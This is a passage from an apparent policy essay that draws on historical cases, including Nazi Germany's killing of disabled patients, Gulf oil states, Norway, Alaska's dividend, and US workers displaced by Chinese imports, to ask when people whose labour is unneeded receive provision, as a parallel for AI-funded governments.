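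Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing programme later that month. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes this to the protests and to public knowledge of the killings. The Conversation (2023) says instead that T4 had reached its quota of 70,000 victims and most of its staff moved on to the murder of the Jews. The protests and the quota may both have influenced the decision, since the number of deaths fits the quota and the order came soon after the sermon.

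In either case, the protest did not save most of those at risk. The killing of children never stopped, and in August 1942 medical staff resumed killing adults more discreetly, with drugs and starvation in ordinary hospitals. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the total at about 250,000 deaths. Pearce counts about 200,000 in Germany and Austria and at least 100,000 elsewhere in occupied Europe.

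The killing also spread to other groups, much as Galen had feared. Hospital staff killed old people, people injured in air raids and foreign forced labourers. According to the Austrian resistance archive DÖW, staff at Hartheim killed between 8,000 and 10,000 concentration camp prisoners, as well as several hundred labourers from eastern Europe who were no longer fit for work. Former T4 staff helped run the death camps at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka.

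### Lost protections and the role of ideology

By 1939, Germans had lost most of their ways to stop a programme of killing patients. The Nazis had banned other parties, imprisoned their opponents and taken control of the press. Hitler never issued a law permitting the killing, but the courts did not stop it. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge responsible for the guardianship of patients in Brandenburg, filed a criminal complaint against one of the programme's leaders in 1940. The Justice Ministry forced him to retire.

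Dictatorship made the killing possible but cannot explain it alone, since Franco's dictatorship in Spain expanded pensions and had no such programme. Much of the motive was ideological. In 1920 a German lawyer and a psychiatrist published a book that argued for killing people whose lives they considered worthless. According to the historian Paul Weindling, Hitler saw spending on disabled people as a threat to the nation's health and rejected the humanitarian basis of the welfare state. Bailer and Wetzel (2019), in *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust*, write that the Nazis judged the victims unfit to live "for racist and economic reasons".

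Similar ideas did less harm where governments faced elections and independent courts, though these did not always protect disabled people. No American state set up a programme to kill patients, but states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people during the twentieth century, and the Supreme Court approved the practice in 1927.

Once the German authorities accepted killing, they needed much weaker reasons for it. By the autumn of 1941, SS and police units had murdered some 30,000 patients in Poland and nearby German provinces to make room for ethnic German settlers. In the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's view, the SS acted there mainly for economic and material reasons. It also reports that the army and the SS used the emptied hospitals for barracks and storage.

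In France, about 45,000 psychiatric patients died of hunger and disease during the German occupation, although the French government had no programme to kill them. Food was short everywhere, but patients shut in asylums could not buy more on the black market or grow their own. Deaths fell after the government granted asylum patients extra rations in December 1942.

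## Oil states that do not need their citizens' labour

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. A fairly small workforce, much of it foreign, can run an oil industry, so the rulers of the richest oil states have had little economic need for most of their citizens. These states are therefore the closest existing parallel to a government funded by income from AI. Some have given their citizens free schools, hospitals and secure government jobs, while others have left most of their people destitute.

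### Two opposed predictions

Scholars of the Middle East who developed rentier state theory in the 1980s expected oil rulers to be generous. They argued that rulers use oil money to win consent, because people who get free services and pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government.

Economists and political scientists who build formal models of dictatorship mostly expect rulers with oil money to keep it rather than spend it on their people. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, draw two reasons from these models. A government that taxes wages and profits gains when healthy, educated people produce more, but a government funded by oil gains much less. Schooling may also create opponents who are better at organising.

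The second prediction is one version of the resource curse, the idea that oil or mineral wealth often leaves a country worse governed and its people worse off. Most statistical studies find that oil-rich countries do worse on health and education. But many of these studies compare oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil raises measured income directly, so a newly rich oil state looks bad beside countries that became rich over generations and built schools along the way. The few studies that avoid this problem find that oil improves health and education on average.

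Brookings' *Even a corrupt government may transfer resource revenues to citizens* describes a model in which a government's need for taxes determines whether it shares oil money with citizens. While oil pays for everything, officials can steal freely, and citizens refuse to pay taxes because they expect officials to steal those too. If oil income falls, the government needs taxes from citizens who don't trust it. It can win their trust by giving them some of its oil money as cash, because it will get money back in taxes only if it behaves honestly. In this model, citizens should expect the least when oil income is highest. Kuwait and Qatar do not fit, since they have some of the highest oil and gas incomes per head in the world and provide generously for their citizens.

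### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin with two countries that had similar resource wealth but treated their people very differently. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource rents per head per year, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Measure of early deaths, per 1,000 births | child mortality | infant mortality |
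| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The two death rates are not directly comparable, because child mortality counts deaths before the age of five and infant mortality only those in the first year. Child mortality in Equatorial Guinea must therefore have been at least 109 per thousand in 2010, so the gap between the countries was wider than the table shows.

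The comparison is also unfair to Equatorial Guinea because it began producing oil on a large scale only in the mid-1990s, about thirty years after Oman, so its government had much less time to spend oil money on clinics. It also started with a higher death rate. But by 2010 it had been rich for over a decade, and its infants were still more likely to die than those in the average sub-Saharan African country, even though most countries in the region had far less money per head. Eibl and Hertog report that President Teodoro Obiang's small entourage monopolised the oil wealth while the vast majority of people lived in abject poverty.

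### How rebellion changed policy in Oman

Oman's history is a better test than the comparison, because its government first withheld its oil money and then began to spend it on the public. Companies found oil there in the mid-1960s. Sultan Said bin Taimur was determined to stay out of debt and stalled most of the few school and health projects he had started. He also thought education was dangerous, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". In 1968 he allocated 75 percent of the budget to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

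By then he faced a serious rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, where insurgents had taken up arms in 1965 with help from leftist movements elsewhere in the Arab world. Their main complaint was that Oman remained poor while its oil income grew and living standards rose in neighbouring countries. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to overthrow the rulers of the whole country and its neighbours. A second movement began to organise young people in the Omani heartland in 1969, and by early 1970 the Dhofar rebels seemed to be winning.

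In July 1970 Qaboos deposed his father, the sultan, with British support. Qaboos and his British advisers believed that Oman needed development to prevent a revolution, and he ordered schools, health centres and water supplies within days of taking power. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29.

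Oil let Qaboos pay for soldiers and schools at the same time. Government spending more than doubled to 46 million rials by 1971 but was still less than revenue. In 1975, after oil prices had soared, he spent more than 500 million rials, 45 percent of it on defence and security. He also offered generous terms to rebels who changed sides. By 1976 his forces had defeated the rest.

Oman also had a new ruler, Qaboos, whose father had been exceptionally tight-fisted, so a more ordinary sultan might have built schools without a revolt. Britain had unusual influence too. But the expansion began three years before the 1973 rise in oil prices, so a windfall cannot explain how it started. British records also show that Qaboos linked development to his government's survival in private, when he had no need to impress the public.

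The Dhofar rebels had no votes, and the government did not need their labour. Their leverage was armed force. This suggests that people whose labour is not needed can still get a government to provide for them if they can threaten its survival.

Oman also differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which an elite stops paying once the danger of revolution has passed. The leftist movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet Oman has kept its public services without giving voters control of the government. Eibl and Hertog suggest that withdrawing benefits would give a new opposition something to organise around. The threat also never vanished completely. When protests broke out in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs and a benefit for jobseekers.

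### Unrest in the other Gulf monarchies

The same sequence happened elsewhere in the Gulf. In the *Supplementary materials* to their paper, Eibl and Hertog describe how Arab nationalists and socialists challenged every Gulf monarchy between the 1930s and 1960s, and how rulers responded with welfare. In Kuwait, a nationalist rally in 1958 reportedly drew 20,000 school students in a country of barely 200,000 people. Public services grew rapidly afterwards. They also grew in Qatar after protests in 1963.

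Rulers were much more willing to share money than power. In 1962 Crown Prince Faisal of Saudi Arabia promised better education, health care and social welfare, as well as political reform. He cut the royal family's allowances and kept his welfare promises but not his political ones. Kuwait's rulers were an exception and allowed real political participation, probably because they wanted international support against Iraq.

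Welfare did not always end opposition. By 1964 more than half of Bahrain's government spending went to health and education, but protests broke out again in 1965.

These cases are not independent, because the same movements inspired the unrest and each ruler could see what happened to his neighbours. Much of the evidence also comes from British diplomats, who repeatedly predicted revolutions that did not happen. Every Gulf monarchy eventually faced a threat, so the region has no unthreatened monarchy for comparison.

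### Testing the threat in other countries

Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern in worldwide data from 1950 onwards. They counted a country as oil-rich if it consistently earned at least $500 per head in oil rents. They identified threats using expert ratings of the strength of each country's movements against the political system. They distinguished movements that wanted to take over the central government from separatist movements, which wanted independence or autonomy for one region.

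For each threatened country, they combined data from unthreatened countries into an artificial comparison that had followed a similar path before the threat appeared. If *Y* is the actual outcome in a later year and *Y*\* is the outcome in this comparison, the estimated effect of the threat is

*Y* − *Y*\*.

For example, if 45 percent of young people in the threatened country were in secondary school and the comparison figure was 30 percent, the effect would be 15 percentage points. The table shows the average effects over the fifteen years after a threat began.

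| Threat and type of country | Secondary enrolment, points | Primary enrolment, points | Threatened countries in secondary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| To central government, oil-rich | +15.0 | +9.7 | 9 |
| Separatist, oil-rich | +0.4 | −8.9 | 4 |
| To central government, oil-poor | −0.5 | −5.9 | 13 |
| Separatist, oil-poor | −5.5 | +11.5 | 6 |

Secondary enrolment rose clearly only in oil-rich countries where a movement threatened the central government. Access to health care and good basic schooling also became more equal in those countries. Eibl and Hertog explain that a government without oil must choose between spending on soldiers and spending on schools. Better national services also do little to satisfy separatists, who mainly want to govern themselves. Some governments even withdraw services from a rebellious region as punishment.

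The contrast is less clear on other measures. Access to education also became more equal in oil-rich countries with separatist movements, and by more than in those where rebels threatened the central government. That estimate rests on only five threatened countries. Eibl and Hertog trust their primary enrolment results least, because they had less data and many countries were already close to full enrolment.

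They checked the results with a second method, which compares changes in threatened and unthreatened countries and lets the effect vary with oil income. For secondary enrolment, their estimates imply

effect in percentage points = −2.97 + 1.22 × ln *R*,

where *R* is oil rents per head in dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. The effect is about 5 points at $500 per head and 8 points at $8,000. This supports the claim that threats matter more where there is more oil, but it is only about half of the 15 points from the first method. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

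Neglect may provoke rebellion, and oil may encourage people to fight for control of the state, so threats do not arise at random. Eibl and Hertog reduce this problem by matching countries on their earlier trends, and their main results hold when they leave out the Middle East and North Africa. But the effect comes mainly from leftist movements, which ask for redistribution, and it does not appear when they replace oil with other minerals or foreign aid. They also cite Nimah Mazaheri's earlier finding that violent protest in oil states reduced welfare provision in the short run.

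Governments also became more repressive after every type of threat, so people who won schools and clinics often lost some freedom or safety. The study did not test whether oil states without a threat provide less than countries without oil, so the evidence that unthreatened rulers keep the oil money comes mainly from cases such as Oman before 1970 and Equatorial Guinea.

### Citizens and migrants in Qatar and Kuwait

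Gulf governments share much of their oil income by giving citizens jobs. In the richest oil states, more than two citizens work in the public sector for every one in a private company, compared with about one public employee for every four or five private ones in most countries. Many of these jobs exist mainly to employ people, and they pay better and are more secure than private work. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait also receive free schooling and health care and help with housing.

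Foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and about two-thirds of Kuwait's, do most of the other work. They build roads, clean houses and staff shops, mostly at low wages, and do not share in the benefits that oil pays for. Very few can become citizens. Their right to stay usually depends on having an employer, so a migrant who can no longer work normally has to leave.

Being useful has not been enough to get migrants provided for. They cannot vote, the authorities can deport those who organise strikes, and employers are allowed to recruit replacements from much poorer countries. After years of foreign criticism ahead of the 2022 football World Cup, Qatar made it easier to change jobs in 2020 and introduced a minimum wage of 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month in 2021. These reforms improved migrants' position as workers but gave them no claim on the country's gas income.

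Citizens also have a financial reason to exclude migrants from their benefits. If Qatar divided what it spends on citizens' benefits equally among all residents, each citizen's share would fall by almost 90%.

Citizenship itself can be insecure. Kuwait has long had a large stateless population without the full benefits of citizens. Since 2024 its government has also taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marriage. The government said these women would keep their social benefits, but they lost their political rights, and with them a means of defending those benefits. The emir had already suspended the elected parliament in May 2024.

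### Whether most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty

Writers on AI sometimes describe oil states as if they were all like Equatorial Guinea. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on the use of AI models and warn that governments living on AI income may lose their incentive to look after citizens, as they believe has happened in oil states. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty."

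Saudi Arabia and Oman have not left most of their citizens destitute. Oman could not have cut child mortality to 9 per thousand, less than a third of the Middle Eastern average, if most of its families had lacked adequate food, clean water and basic medical care. Saudi Arabia's child mortality is also low, and a large share of its employed citizens have government jobs that pay more than most private work. Good household poverty figures are scarce for both countries, and some of their citizens are certainly poor, but mass destitution would show up in the health data. Describing citizens as destitute is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where the economy collapsed after 2013.

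The mistake also affects the argument. Irwin and colleagues use oil states to show that governments neglect people whose work they do not need. But Saudi Arabia and Oman need little of their citizens' labour and still provide for them. They began doing so on a large scale when their rulers feared being overthrown. Both cases therefore support the claim that provision depends on leverage more than the claim that neglect is inevitable.

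### Norway had democracy before oil

Norwegians could already control their government when oil companies made their first big discovery in the North Sea in 1969. All adults had been able to vote for half a century. In 1967, Norway had introduced a national insurance scheme that gave residents a basic pension whether or not they had worked. Politicians who wanted to keep the oil money for themselves would have needed the votes of people who already expected the state to provide for them.

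Norway's parliament set up a national oil fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund invests abroad and was worth about 20 trillion kroner in 2025, or roughly 3.5 million kroner for each inhabitant. Under a rule adopted in 2001, the government may spend only the return it expects the fund to earn after inflation, now set at 3 percent a year on average, though it can spend more in a crisis. The money goes into the national budget rather than to citizens as a cash dividend, and it helps pay for pensions, hospitals and schools, which also reach people who cannot work.

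Norway shows that a democracy can share a huge resource income widely and save much of it for later generations. Democracy may not be the only reason, because Norway had an honest and capable civil service before the oil arrived. Norway also still depends on its citizens' labour. Most adults have jobs, and taxes on their work and spending fund much of the budget, so Norwegians have never had to rely on votes alone to protect their benefits.

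### Alaska's dividend since 2016

Alaska pays its oil wealth directly to residents. Its people elect their government and most working-age adults have jobs, so it is not a rentier state in the Gulf sense. But it has no state income tax, and oil once supplied about 85 percent of state revenue (Kaznacheev 2026, *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*).

In 1969 Alaska sold drilling rights for $900 million in a single sale, more than the state's annual budget, and the government rapidly increased its spending. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to put some of the money out of politicians' reach. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The government may spend the fund's earnings but not its capital.

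A 1980 law provided for an annual payment from those earnings, the Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD), but the US Supreme Court struck the law down in 1982. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* records that the legislature replaced it with equal payments to everyone who had lived in Alaska for six months. Children qualify, and so do permanent residents who are not US citizens, unlike in the Gulf.

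For over thirty years, a formula in state law set the dividend based on the fund's average earnings over several years. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, leaving the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of the money for that year's dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017. The constitution protected the fund's capital but did not guarantee a dividend, and the court ruled that spending the fund's income is "subject to normal appropriation and veto budgetary processes," according to the Alaska Department of Law.

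The legislature changed the system again in 2018. The state now draws about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, and legislators divide this money between the dividend and public services. The old formula remains in law, but legislators have not followed it. The payments below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* up to 2024, and from announcements for 2025 and 2026.

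| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

The large payment in 2022 followed a jump in oil prices. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. The 2026 figure includes a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

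Alaska's record since 2016 suggests that politicians can interfere with the dividend without ending their careers, contrary to the common view repeated by Kaznacheev, who admires the Alaskan system, that they risk doing so. Dunleavy campaigned for a full dividend and won two elections, but the legislature never agreed to the full dividend he proposed in each of his eight budgets (Sabbatini, 2026, *First the House budget had no PFD*).

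The 2026 budget shows why. In the spring, a House committee voted 6 to 5 for a full dividend of more than $3,650 each, costing about $2.47 billion in total. Most of the money would have come from a reserve that the legislature can use only with a three-quarters vote in both chambers, and the committee's leaders said they would not get that vote. The full House then passed a version that would have paid about $1,500. Sabbatini reported in May that the final compromise combined the $1,200 payment with $144 million more for education. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division put the cost of the $1,000 dividend itself at $674 million, about $1.8 billion less than the committee's plan.

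Most of Alaska's voters receive the dividend, but they also use schools and roads and would pay any new income tax. Cutting the dividend lets legislators balance the budget without raising taxes, but it hurts poor families most. A family of four received $4,800 in 2026 instead of the roughly $14,600 due under the formula, and it lost the same $9,800 whether the parents were unemployed or wealthy. An income tax would have taken much more from the wealthy family. Kaznacheev cites research finding that the dividend has kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans above the poverty line since 1990, so smaller payments probably push some people below it.

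Alaskans' votes have therefore preserved the dividend but not its value. American pensioners have defended Social Security more successfully, perhaps because many of them live on it, while most Alaskans treat the dividend as an addition to their wages. If they had no wages, they would have a stronger reason to fight for it, but the same cuts would do them far more harm.

Some politicians want to end the dividend altogether. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed replacing it with a final payment of $10,000 (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*). That equals ten years of dividends at the 2025 rate but less than three under the formula, and future Alaskans would get nothing.

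Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the election in November, plans to amend the constitutional rules on the fund. In 2021 he helped lead a group of legislators who recommended giving the dividend constitutional protection. *The fiscal amendment* (Keithley, 2026) argues that he should now include that protection in his amendment, because one that covered only the fund would secure the government's revenue but let the legislature decide how much families are paid.

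## American factory workers displaced by imports from China

Competition from China cost the United States between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs from 2000 to 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). The people who lost these jobs could vote and lived in a far richer country than the handloom weavers did. Even so, government benefits replaced only about a seventh of the wages their communities lost.

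The country as a whole probably gained a little from the trade, because cheaper imports let consumers buy more. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson 2021) cites two models that estimate an average gain in real income of about 0.2 percent, and a third that estimates a loss of 0.35 percent. If the first two are right, the winners could in principle have compensated every loser and still come out slightly ahead. But the taxes needed to do this would have discouraged some useful activity, and that loss could have used up the whole gain.

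### How economists measured the losses

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Some specialised in furniture, toys or clothes, which China began to export in huge quantities, while others made goods that China hardly sold abroad. The study measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports as

*X* = (1 / *L*) × Σ (*e* / *E*) × *M*,

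where *L* is the number of workers in the area and Σ means adding up over all industries. For each industry, *e* is local employment, *E* is national employment and *M* is the growth in American imports from China. Suppose an area with 50,000 workers has 2 percent of the country's furniture jobs, and furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion. The area's share is $100 million, so its exposure is $2,000 per worker.

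American imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories and hide the damage from competition. The economists therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to predict each area's exposure. This method works if those exports grew mainly because of changes in China, such as market reforms and its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001.

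For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age adults with factory jobs fell by 0.60 percentage points. Other local employers did not hire more people to make up for this. Average weekly pay fell by about 0.8 percent. The fall was in shops, services and other work outside manufacturing, because former factory workers were competing for these jobs and local people had less money to spend.

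### How much of the loss benefits replaced

The same $1,000 of exposure reduced wages and salaries by $549 a year per working-age adult. Government transfers rose by only $58 a year per resident, as the table shows.

| Programme | Extra spending per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10.00 |
| Social Security disability benefits | $8.40 |
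| Federal aid to people with low incomes | $7.20 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All transfers, including some not listed | $57.73 |

The wage figure is per working-age adult, while the transfer figure also counts children and old people, so the two are not directly comparable. Autor and colleagues also give the rise in transfers as $113 per worker. About 70 percent of working-age adults had jobs, so this is roughly $79 per working-age adult, or 14 percent of the lost wages. Households received less than this in cash, because the largest item paid for medical care. In census data, income from Social Security and welfare rose by $17 per working-age adult, about 3 percent of the lost wages.

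These are averages for whole communities, so they do not show how much any one laid-off worker got back. The estimates for medical benefits and for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress had created for workers who lost their jobs to trade, are also imprecise. The estimate for disability benefits is much more precise, and these benefits rose more than thirty times as much as Trade Adjustment Assistance.

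Most of the help therefore came from programmes for people who were old, ill or disabled. A laid-off worker of 63 could retire early, and one with a bad back might qualify for disability benefits, but a healthy worker of 40 had little to claim once unemployment benefits ran out. Because claimants had to show that they could not hold a job, disability benefits replaced their wages and helped them leave work for good.

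The pattern lasted long after Chinese competition stopped growing around 2010. Autor and colleagues found that by 2019, income per person had grown by 1.8 percentage points less in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. That figure includes government transfers, which had grown by about 2.7 percentage points more in the more exposed area. If transfers are 15 percent of income, their extra growth added about 0.4 percent to income, or less than a fifth of what the area would otherwise have lost. Social Security and Medicare again accounted for most of the increase, while means-tested aid for poor households hardly responded.

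### Places recovered but their factory workers did not

American areas that were exposed to Chinese imports but had more graduates than average eventually recovered their employment rates, partly because some residents left. Exposed areas with fewer graduates lost jobs outside manufacturing as well, and few people moved away. Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed areas in the country. In 2000, 16 percent of Hickory's working-age adults had degrees and 43 percent had factory jobs, compared with 34 percent and 17 percent in Raleigh-Cary.

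By 2013, exposed areas as a whole had gained enough jobs in shops, health care, schools and restaurants to replace the factory jobs they had lost. But population grew faster than employment, and about two-thirds of the job growth was in the bottom third of the national wage distribution.

The new jobs mostly went to people other than the former factory workers. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus People*, used government records that follow individual workers, which the earlier studies did not have. Most of the new workers were immigrants or young adults who had been children when the competition began, and more than half were women. The factory workers became less likely to move to another area than similar workers elsewhere. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly. Employment fell sharply among the lowest-paid third, while the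 highest-paid third had almost caught up with similar workers elsewhere by 2019.

Handloom weaving had shrunk in much the same way. A town's official job figures can therefore recover while the people who lost their livelihoods remain worse off. The American workers still had some protection, because many factories stayed open despite Chinese competition. If machines could do nearly all factory work, most of these workers would not stay in manufacturing until retirement.

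### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has had a programme for workers displaced by trade since 1962. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for training and gave people an income while they studied. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) says participants could draw unemployment benefits and TAA payments for up to 130 weeks in total. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $45,000 a year to $30,000 would lose $30,000 over those two years and get back $10,000, with no further payments after that.

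TAA has served more than five million people since 1974 and could be fairly generous to those who received it. The U.S. Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) gives averages of $13,000 for training and $23,000 for income support. But the programme did little for exposed communities as a whole, because few of the people who lost income there received it.

Evaluations of TAA have reached different conclusions. A 2012 study for the Department of Labor found that, four years after losing their jobs, participants worked about as much as similar unemployed workers but earned less. The economist Benjamin Hyman later made a better comparison, using the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others, so whether a group of workers got help depended partly on who handled its case. He found that approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten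 years by about $50,000, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. This is good evidence that retraining can help, at least while there are other jobs to train for.

Congress let TAA lapse while some workers still needed it. Under a 2015 law, the eligibility rules became stricter in July 2021. Service workers no longer qualified, and moving a factory to China largely stopped counting as a reason for help. On 1 July 2022 the government stopped approving new groups of workers. The House of Representatives had passed two bills that would have extended TAA, but neither extension became law.

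By March 2025, 1,147 applications covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting for an investigation that the law did not allow. As of September 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor still could not accept new applications. The office of Representative Linda Sánchez drafted the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) in March to restore the programme.

The timing of the lapse suggests that TAA was probably one of the concessions supporters of free trade made to get trade laws through Congress. Congress had usually renewed the programme alongside laws that expanded trade, including the 2015 law that made it easier for the president to negotiate trade agreements. Once Congress had few new trade agreements to pass, displaced workers' allies had less to bargain with.

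### Why voters got tariffs instead of compensation

Displaced factory workers could vote, but they were a small minority of the electorate. Many lived in small and medium-sized towns in the Southeast and Midwest, so most members of Congress had few of them as constituents, whereas pensioners live in every district. Most Americans also gained a little from cheaper goods and had no reason to fear losing their own jobs to Chinese imports.

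The way TAA worked also kept its cost down. A group of workers, or their union, employer or state agency, had to apply to the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Each worker then had to claim benefits from a state agency, and usually had to enrol in training to receive income support. In 2021, only about half of participants received training, and less than 1 percent received help to look for work elsewhere or move. People who did not know that imports had caused their layoff might never apply.

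Voters in the exposed areas changed American politics, but mostly in ways that did not bring them larger benefits. Autor and colleagues report that these areas became more likely to elect right-wing Republicans, often in place of moderate Democrats. In 2018 and 2019, President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods and promised to bring factory jobs back. The jobs did not return and prices rose, yet people in communities the tariffs protected became more likely to vote for Trump in 2020. In a 2019 poll, 80 percent of Republican voters supported tariffs.

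This suggests that many people wanted their old kind of job more than compensation. The handloom weavers had also asked Parliament for better pay for their work before anything else. A preference for jobs weakens the political case for compensation, because politicians can win votes by promising to restore work even if they fail to do it. The voting evidence has other explanations, since exposed areas also saw rapid immigration after 2010.

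### What benefits cannot replace

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, offers one explanation of why people may turn to populist parties even when the state pays them benefits. A job can provide purpose, company and social standing as well as money. In a simplified version of the paper's model, the yearly payment that would persuade someone to stop working is

*T* = *M* + *V*,

where *M* is the person's pay and *V* is the value, in money, of everything else the job offers compared with life outside it. If a worker earns $45,000 and values the rest at $5,000, a benefit of $45,000 still leaves that worker worse off. Jacobs argues that lost status can then push people towards parties that promise to restore the past, even if those parties oppose larger benefits.

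Jacobs tested parts of this theory with a 2026 survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. A fifth of workers said they would not leave their jobs even for a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their pay. The share was 17 percent among blue-collar workers and 21 percent among white-collar workers.

But most workers said they would leave their jobs for their full pay or less. Half of those who mainly valued their jobs for the money would accept 70 percent of their pay or less, and half of those who mainly valued a sense of purpose would accept 80 percent or less. In the model, *V* is negative for these people, which means they would rather have the free time. The survey also asked people with jobs to imagine choosing to leave, which is very different from losing work when the main local employer closes.

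Displaced American workers lost enough money to explain much of their anger, even without any loss of meaning in their lives. Benefits replaced so little of that money that the United States never tested whether full compensation would have satisfied them. The wish for work and status explains better than the lost money why voters chose tariffs and right-wing candidates over parties that favoured larger benefits.

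### Denmark's more generous system

Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily but gives the unemployed generous benefits and extensive help finding work, a combination known as flexicurity. Members of its unemployment insurance funds can receive up to 90 percent of their previous pay, though a cap leaves many with much less. They do not have to show that they lost their jobs because of imports.

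Antoine Bertheau and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in seven European countries. Danish and Swedish workers lost the least income. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as large, mainly because fewer workers there found new jobs. Losses tended to be smaller where governments spent more on training and job search. The study did not include the United States or isolate the effects of Chinese imports, so it cannot show how Denmark's system would have worked in Hickory.

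Generous benefits do not seem to have made Danes care less about work. In Jacobs's survey, only 19 percent of the Danish workers the study could classify valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits, compared with 38 percent of Americans. The exact shares are uncertain because when people rated pay and another reason equally highly, the study usually counted them under the other reason. The benefits also did not keep populists out of Danish politics. The anti-immigration Danish People's Party won 21 percent of the vote in 2015, though it also promised to protect welfare for Danes.

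Denmark's system still depends on most people finding work again. Its unemployment insurance normally lasts two years, after which people have to rely on lower, means-tested assistance.

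## Which conditions went with provision

Some people whose labour nobody needed received secure pensions, while others starved. The eight cases differ in what those people could withhold or threaten, and in who controlled the money.

| Case | Who was unneeded | Their leverage | Who decided and who paid | What they received | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parish relief before 1834 | Farm labourers in winter, old people, widows | Farmers needed the labourers at harvest | Farmers ran most rural parishes; local ratepayers paid | Small payments, usually on top of other income | Over two centuries, until Parliament restricted it |
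| Hand spinners and handloom weavers | Women who spun yarn, then weavers | Petitions, but few votes and no effective strikes | Parliament refused special help; parishes and charities paid | Parish relief and some charity | Relief continued but never replaced lost earnings |
| Poor Law reform of 1834 | Able-bodied people without enough work | Riots and protests, without votes | Parliament, then boards that favoured property owners; local ratepayers paid | Workhouse places or smaller payments at home | Spending per head stayed low for fifty years |
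| Famines of the 1840s and 1850s | Irish labourers and smallholders, Highland crofters | Riots, until hunger weakened people | Ministers, landlords and charities decided; the Treasury, Irish ratepayers and donors paid | Ireland: public works, soup and workhouses. Highlands: meal in return for work | Soup kitchens closed in 1847, the Highland board in 1850 |
| German and British welfare states | Sick, old and unemployed workers | Unions, votes and military service | National governments decided; workers, employers and taxpayers paid | Insurance and pensions, later a minimum income in Britain | Yes, despite cuts |
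| Old and disabled people | People whom nobody expected to work | Votes in democracies; none for patients in Nazi Germany | National governments decided; workers and taxpayers paid | Pensions and less secure disability benefits; Nazi doctors killed patients | Pensions have lasted for generations |
| Oil states | Most citizens of the richest ones | Threat of revolt in the Gulf; votes in Norway and Alaska | Rulers or parliaments decided; oil income paid | Free services and government jobs in the Gulf; very little in Equatorial Guinea | Mostly, but Alaska cut its dividend |
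| American factory workers | Workers whose factories lost business to China | Votes, but as a small minority | Congress decided; federal taxpayers paid | About a seventh of their communities' lost wages | Pensions and disability benefits did; trade assistance lapsed |

### Need for workers and soldiers

Employers sometimes supported relief because they expected to need the same workers again. English farmers let the parish support their labourers through the winter, and Britain's first unemployment insurance covered trades where a laid-off man could expect to find work again within months. Boyer notes in *Politics and Welfare* that even the royal commission behind the 1834 reform recognised the farmers' motive, reporting that they could dismiss and rehire labourers as they pleased while other people paid part of the wages.

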